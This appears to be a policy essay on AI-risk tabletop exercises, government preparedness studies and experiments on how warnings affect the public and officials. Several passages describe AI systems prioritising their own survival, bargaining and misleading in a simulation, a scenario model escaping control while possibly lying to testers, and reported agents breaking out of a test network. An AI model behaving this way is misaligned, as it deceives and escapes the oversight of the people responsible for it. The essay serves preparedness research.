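The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027* in which one participant plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking that role in a group of a dozen players. Other roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and the AI becomes more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice rolls determine the AI's values. In Adler's game, the resulting AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

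When a person plays the AI, the other players can see how it could bargain and mislead, which a written briefing can only describe. But Adler points out that a human's plans are probably worse than a superintelligence's. A group that beats the human player has therefore learned little about whether it could beat a superintelligence.

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing before 2020, usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator works out the results. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game usually takes four to five hours and quotes one of its creators as saying that attempts to shorten it much further have failed.

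| | Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | About a week | Several months to years | About a decade |
| Who controls the AI | The written scenario | A player, after dice set its values | The teams and the facilitator |
| Do players' choices change events? | No | Yes, but the pace of AI progress is fixed | Yes |
| Best use | Finding gaps in an emergency plan | Seeing how an AI might pursue its own aims | Exploring competition between states and companies |

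*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually moved faster than governments could regulate them. Rivals often negotiated only at the end, when time was short, and usually failed to reach a satisfactory agreement. Military conflict never improved the outcome. In some games, governments acted firmly on safety early and then lost interest, a useful warning for a country that has just passed its first AI law.

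These patterns are weak evidence about the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies often did. Three facilitators who had helped create the game ran it, judged players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases. Most players already knew about AI or were training to work on it. The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students, but the list of these groups has no separate category for governments.

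### Authority and thresholds

Exercises in Europe came closer to testing officials in their own jobs. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues put 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of the cabinet (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost the influence it had gained by working with FlowGPT's developer.

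Officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem when they could have been responding. They had no independent way to check what the developer told them about its model. Restricting the model would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. A plan can name a lead department for a cyberattack without accounting for the government's financial and reputational stake in the company it must restrain.

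Coordination can fail even when everyone knows who is in charge, and an exercise can reveal failures that a list of responsibilities would not. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. Some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. An observer found that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other", and teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones.

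### The 2024 study of American preparedness

Officials can find some of the same gaps without playing a game. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies. In one, an AI system speeds up its own development and escapes control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible scenario and asked how officials would learn of the threat, what they could do and what was missing.

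In the loss-of-control story, a new model makes AI research about ten times faster. Some of the company's staff are alarmed but don't know who in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The model mostly behaves well in tests, but the testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. Wasil and colleagues chose the story because it was plausible, but they did not estimate how likely it was.

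They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. Their ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies, inspectors based inside AI companies, regular drills, a clearer division of responsibility, and plans with set triggers for activating them. Two years later, European officials in RAND's exercises lost time because they had no such triggers. Exercises may still be better at persuading officials to fix a gap, since officials may remember losing half an hour to an argument. Nobody has measured this effect.

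Some of what the study recommended has since begun. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that federal officials and companies simulated an attack on a critical AI system in June 2024. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for its second AI exercise. The exercise aimed to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, rather than to practise responding to agents that attack on their own.

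The government has also sought earlier access to new models. In June 2026, the White House began developing a framework under which the government could test a company's most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the scheme is voluntary and that officials told companies it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wasil and colleagues had proposed a much stronger arrangement, with permanent inspectors who have privileged access.

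The largest change is that part of the loss-of-control story has happened. In 2024 the testers in the story feared that a model might soon hack its way out of a company's secure network. OpenAI's agents got out of a test network before they attacked Hugging Face. Congress is still asking whether the country is ready. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) urged two House subcommittees to "shore up our institutions" after three cyber incidents and a technology outage. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces another hearing on 10 December, about readiness for a major incident.

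### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants were randomly assigned to see news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

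The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms. People remained more worried about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend warnings of extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes calls them "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

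The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a person has a fixed amount of worry, but they can't show what happens in a ministry or parliament. A committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one subject to add another, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. One subject did displace others in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on the frontier, though readers could still find those subjects covered elsewhere.

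Concern also does not always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that in message tests people responded more to threats closer to home, such as losing work or harm to mental health. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group. A message that mobilises people does not necessarily leave them better informed.

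Agreement also depends heavily on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two polls that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A campaign that polled one group before its briefings and a different group afterwards could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the briefings.

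### Experiments on politicians and officials

Almost all experiments on AI messages use members of the public. The nearest thing to a test on specialists is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. This is a good design because it compares experts who read a warning with experts who read something else about AI. However, AI experts know far more about the subject than most ministers.

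Experiments with politicians on other subjects have had mixed results. In a 2021 study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, mayors and other officials changed their beliefs when they learned research findings, and gave more weight to larger studies. Telling mayors that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes raised the share of municipalities sending them by 10 percentage points. This shows that a briefing can change policy, at least when the measure is cheap, tested and within the listener's power, though few proposals about AI catastrophes meet all three conditions.

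A 2019 study of 954 Danish politicians by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues was less encouraging. They asked the politicians to interpret simple evidence about public services, such as satisfaction figures for two providers. The politicians made more mistakes when the correct answer conflicted with their political views, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those views. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested policymakers at workshops run by development banks and found that the policymakers responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Printing a wide margin of error in an AI briefing may therefore affect readers' confidence less than the writer expects.

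The Danish pattern may also appear in RAND's exercises. The first *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company then says it has already done so. Participants all received the same facts, but those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried most about safety wanted an understanding with China. Without a measure of their views beforehand, nobody can say whether the exercise changed them.

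### What repeated false alarms do

Wasil and colleagues recount that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack had happened by early December 2026. That does not refute his claim, which was about what AI could make possible, but a senator may well remember it as a false alarm.

Even a perfectly judged warning about an unlikely danger will usually look wrong afterwards. If an adviser gives ten independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none does. A minister who stops listening after ten such warnings come to nothing may be dismissing a good adviser.

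The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, and it conflicts. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in American areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 study, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. The earlier result deserves somewhat more weight because it is based on deaths and injuries rather than on what people reported about themselves.

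We can't learn much about ministers from either study. A family under a tornado warning finds out within the hour whether it was right and loses little by sheltering, while a government may wait years to learn whether a warning about AI was sound and may spend millions on precautions. An adviser can limit the damage from a false alarm by stating in advance what would count as one. "AI might enable an attack by 2026" can never be clearly wrong, but "there is a 10% chance of an attack with more than 50 casualties by the end of 2026" can at least be scored alongside other forecasts.

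### A trial that measures judgement

ControlAI counts the lawmakers who sign its statement, and other organisers ask participants whether an exercise was useful. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre that helped create the game of the same name, says that the game's team surveys players before and after they play. This is better evidence than signatures or participants' ratings, but without a comparison group, the surveys cannot separate the game's effect from the effects of news or of answering the same questions twice. A rise in concern is also ambiguous, because it is an improvement only in people who were not worried enough beforehand.

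A government could find out more by randomly assigning officials to one of three sessions of equal length: an AI exercise, time to read a written briefing on the same evidence, or an exercise about flooding. The flood group would show how officials answer without an AI briefing, and could do the AI exercise afterwards. Evaluators independent of the organisers would write the tests, publish their plan beforehand and mark the answers without knowing who attended which session.

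In one test, officials would read 20 short warnings about AI and mark the ones they would act on. Half the warnings would be well supported, and half would have a serious flaw, such as relying on a company's claim from a trial with two people. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Acts on sound warnings | Acts on flawed warnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI briefing | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
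| Briefing that only raises concern | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Briefing that improves judgement | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

The briefing in the second row would score higher on a survey of concern. But the last column shows that its audience became more willing to believe everything and no better at telling good evidence from bad.

Officials would also estimate the probability that each of ten events will happen within a year, such as a developer reporting an escape by its agents. The evaluators would count each result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference between each forecast and the result, and average the squares, so lower scores are better. Suppose two of the ten events happen. An official who gave every event a 20% chance scores 0.16. One who became alarmed and gave every event 50% scores 0.25. One who gave 60% to the two that happened and 10% to the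 rest scores 0.04. Repeating both tests with new questions six months later would show whether any improvement lasts.

The trial would need more participants than most exercises but would still be feasible. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups normally takes about 63 people in each. Players in the same session influence one another, though, so 12 people in one room provide less information than 12 tested separately. If scores within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.1, to about 132 in each group. That is 11 sessions of 12 officials for each kind of exercise, which is a small number for an organisation that has already run hundreds.

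Good forecasts about small incidents would not prove that an official could judge the risk of a catastrophe, and officials who volunteer may be more open-minded than those who refuse. Getting permission may be the harder problem, because few departments will want to publish how well their senior staff can tell a sound warning from a flawed one. The organisers should therefore offer to release results only for whole groups, and get agreement to publish before anyone sees the scores.
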